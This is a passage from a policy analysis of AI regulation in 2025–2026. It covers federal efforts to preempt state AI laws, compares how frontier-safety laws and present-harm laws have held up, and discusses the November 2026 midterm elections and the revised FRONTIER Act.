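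Unlike a voluntary commitment, a law that binds every developer removes the fear that a rival will keep going, at least among the companies it covers. Amodei has since called for a slowdown across the industry, which is consistent with refusing to pause alone.

### The campaign to preempt state laws

The longest-running effort against state AI laws began in Congress with a proposed ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025. Colorado Governor Jared Polis had supported it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general was among 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

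Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department was supposed to list those laws by 11 March 2026. It had not published the list when the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

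Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these federal measures is a statute. Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. The federal government may not need to win in court if a lawsuit or letter can persuade a state to back down first.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The estimate comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. It depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and nobody can fully check it until the 2030s. The case for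 preemption therefore relies on a forecast about AI, as the case for the safety laws does.

The association's arguments don't always work. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut Governor Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Two years earlier, his veto threat had left Colorado alone in enacting such a law.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. An accompanying document from Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws that Congress would "federalize", though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake". Later that month, 203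 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against it. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The sponsors responded by narrowing the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. But the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the frontier laws. It would leave Colorado's rules for employers and lenders largely intact, so this version of preemption threatens laws about catastrophe more than laws about present harms.

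### Why present-harm laws lost more than frontier laws

So far, the two broadest laws dealing with harm that people already suffer have done worse than the frontier laws, although advocates might expect such laws to last longer.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Discrimination by existing software | Developers and businesses in many industries | Replaced by a much narrower law |
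| EU high-risk rules | Unsafe or unfair use of existing systems | Developers and users in many industries | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Fake nude images of real people | Providers of tools that make them | In force; xAI has appealed |
| EU general-purpose rules | Several, including systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
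| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Frontier developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Frontier developers | Narrowed before signature; begins January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Frontier developers | Begins January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophe and harm to children | Frontier developers | Never enacted |

The two groups of laws differ in several ways besides how near the danger is, and any of these could explain the result. The result therefore does not show that a distant danger protects a law better than a present one.

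Colorado's act would have covered employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals as well as software companies, so nearly every legislator had constituents who would have to comply. Frontier laws cover what National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) calls "a small set of developers". Those developers are very rich, so frontier laws may provoke less opposition than Colorado's act, despite Patashnik's warning about laws that concentrate their costs on a few. Suppose one law costs each of five developers $10 million a year and another costs each of 2,000 businesses $50,000. If each developer has $10 billion in revenue and each business has $2 million, the first law costs each developer 0.1 percent of its revenue and the second costs each business 2.5 percent. The second law also costs twice as much in total ($100 million against $50 million) and gives 2,000 owners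 a reason to complain to their legislators.

The best-supported explanation is that states roll back the duties that demand the most of companies, because it can be tested within a single law. Colorado dropped its annual assessments but kept its notices, and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models but kept its reports. Each state dropped the more demanding of two duties that had the same justification. Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images also fits this explanation. Each violation can cost $500,000, but most companies can comply by not offering such a tool. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) explains that the judge refused to block the ban mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ban's survival in court is weaker evidence than it seems.

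**Support from large developers.** Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, while Colorado's act had no comparable business ally. Such support helps a governor argue that a law won't drive companies away. But it may partly reflect low compliance costs, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California required them to. Its value is also limited, as Utah's bill had much the same requirements as California's law and still failed once the White House opposed it.

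California's SB 53 may be too new to have run into the trouble that Colorado's act did. California enacted it in September 2025, about 14 months ago, while Colorado first delayed its act 15 months after signing it and replaced it after two years. However, SB 53's duties began on schedule, and those in Colorado's act never took effect. Age also can't explain why EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose rules, since both belong to the same act. That comparison is imperfect, though, because developers of general-purpose models had an official code of practice to follow by the summer of 2025, while the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished.

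Frontier AI laws look more durable than they are because most of the weakening came before enactment, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul renegotiated the RAISE Act. Colorado enacted a demanding law and weakened it afterward, so a count of rollbacks after signature would include Colorado but not the other two.

There are too few laws to tell how much each of these differences contributed. Together, they explain the pattern better than whether a law addresses present or future harms. If cost determines which requirements survive, Illinois's audit requirement should come under pressure before its reporting requirements, whether or not AGI has arrived.

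### The November 2026 elections

Voters moved away from rollback in November 2026, whereas the industry-pressure account would predict further retreat. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

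Public First, a group whose funders include Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million to support light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats. The group also spent more than $4.1 million on South Carolina's Senate race, its side's biggest general election bet according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), but its Republican candidate lost in a heavily Republican state.

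The legislators behind the state laws had mixed results in elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House. So did Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado act that his state had replaced six months earlier. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Defeating Bores may have hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million to the group after protests from his own employees.

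AI probably did not decide the midterm election. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, they ranked tenth of 11 issues. Voters who dislike AI can still vote on the cost of living. But cautious legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's money and should worry more about appearing too lenient toward the industry.

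On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act in which federal law would set a minimum standard. States could keep more protective rules, and federal law would override only weaker ones. If Congress required developers to report a serious incident within seven days, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline but California would lose its 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require an audit every year but keep the results private, while federal law required a published audit every two years. Somebody would have to decide which of these is "more protective". Trahan has not yet published the full text.

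The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. She would then need support from other Republicans, because the Democrats are still four short of 60 Senate votes and Trump could veto the bill. The industry can't get its own version of preemption through a Democratic House.

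If 2027 ends without AGI, opponents of the frontier laws may point to that in January 2028. Democrats will still control both chambers of Congress then, and will probably still hold most governorships, so a repeal that year looks unlikely. However, Colorado's Democrats replaced their own AI act once enough businesses had complained about its cost, without a Republican majority or a failed AGI forecast.
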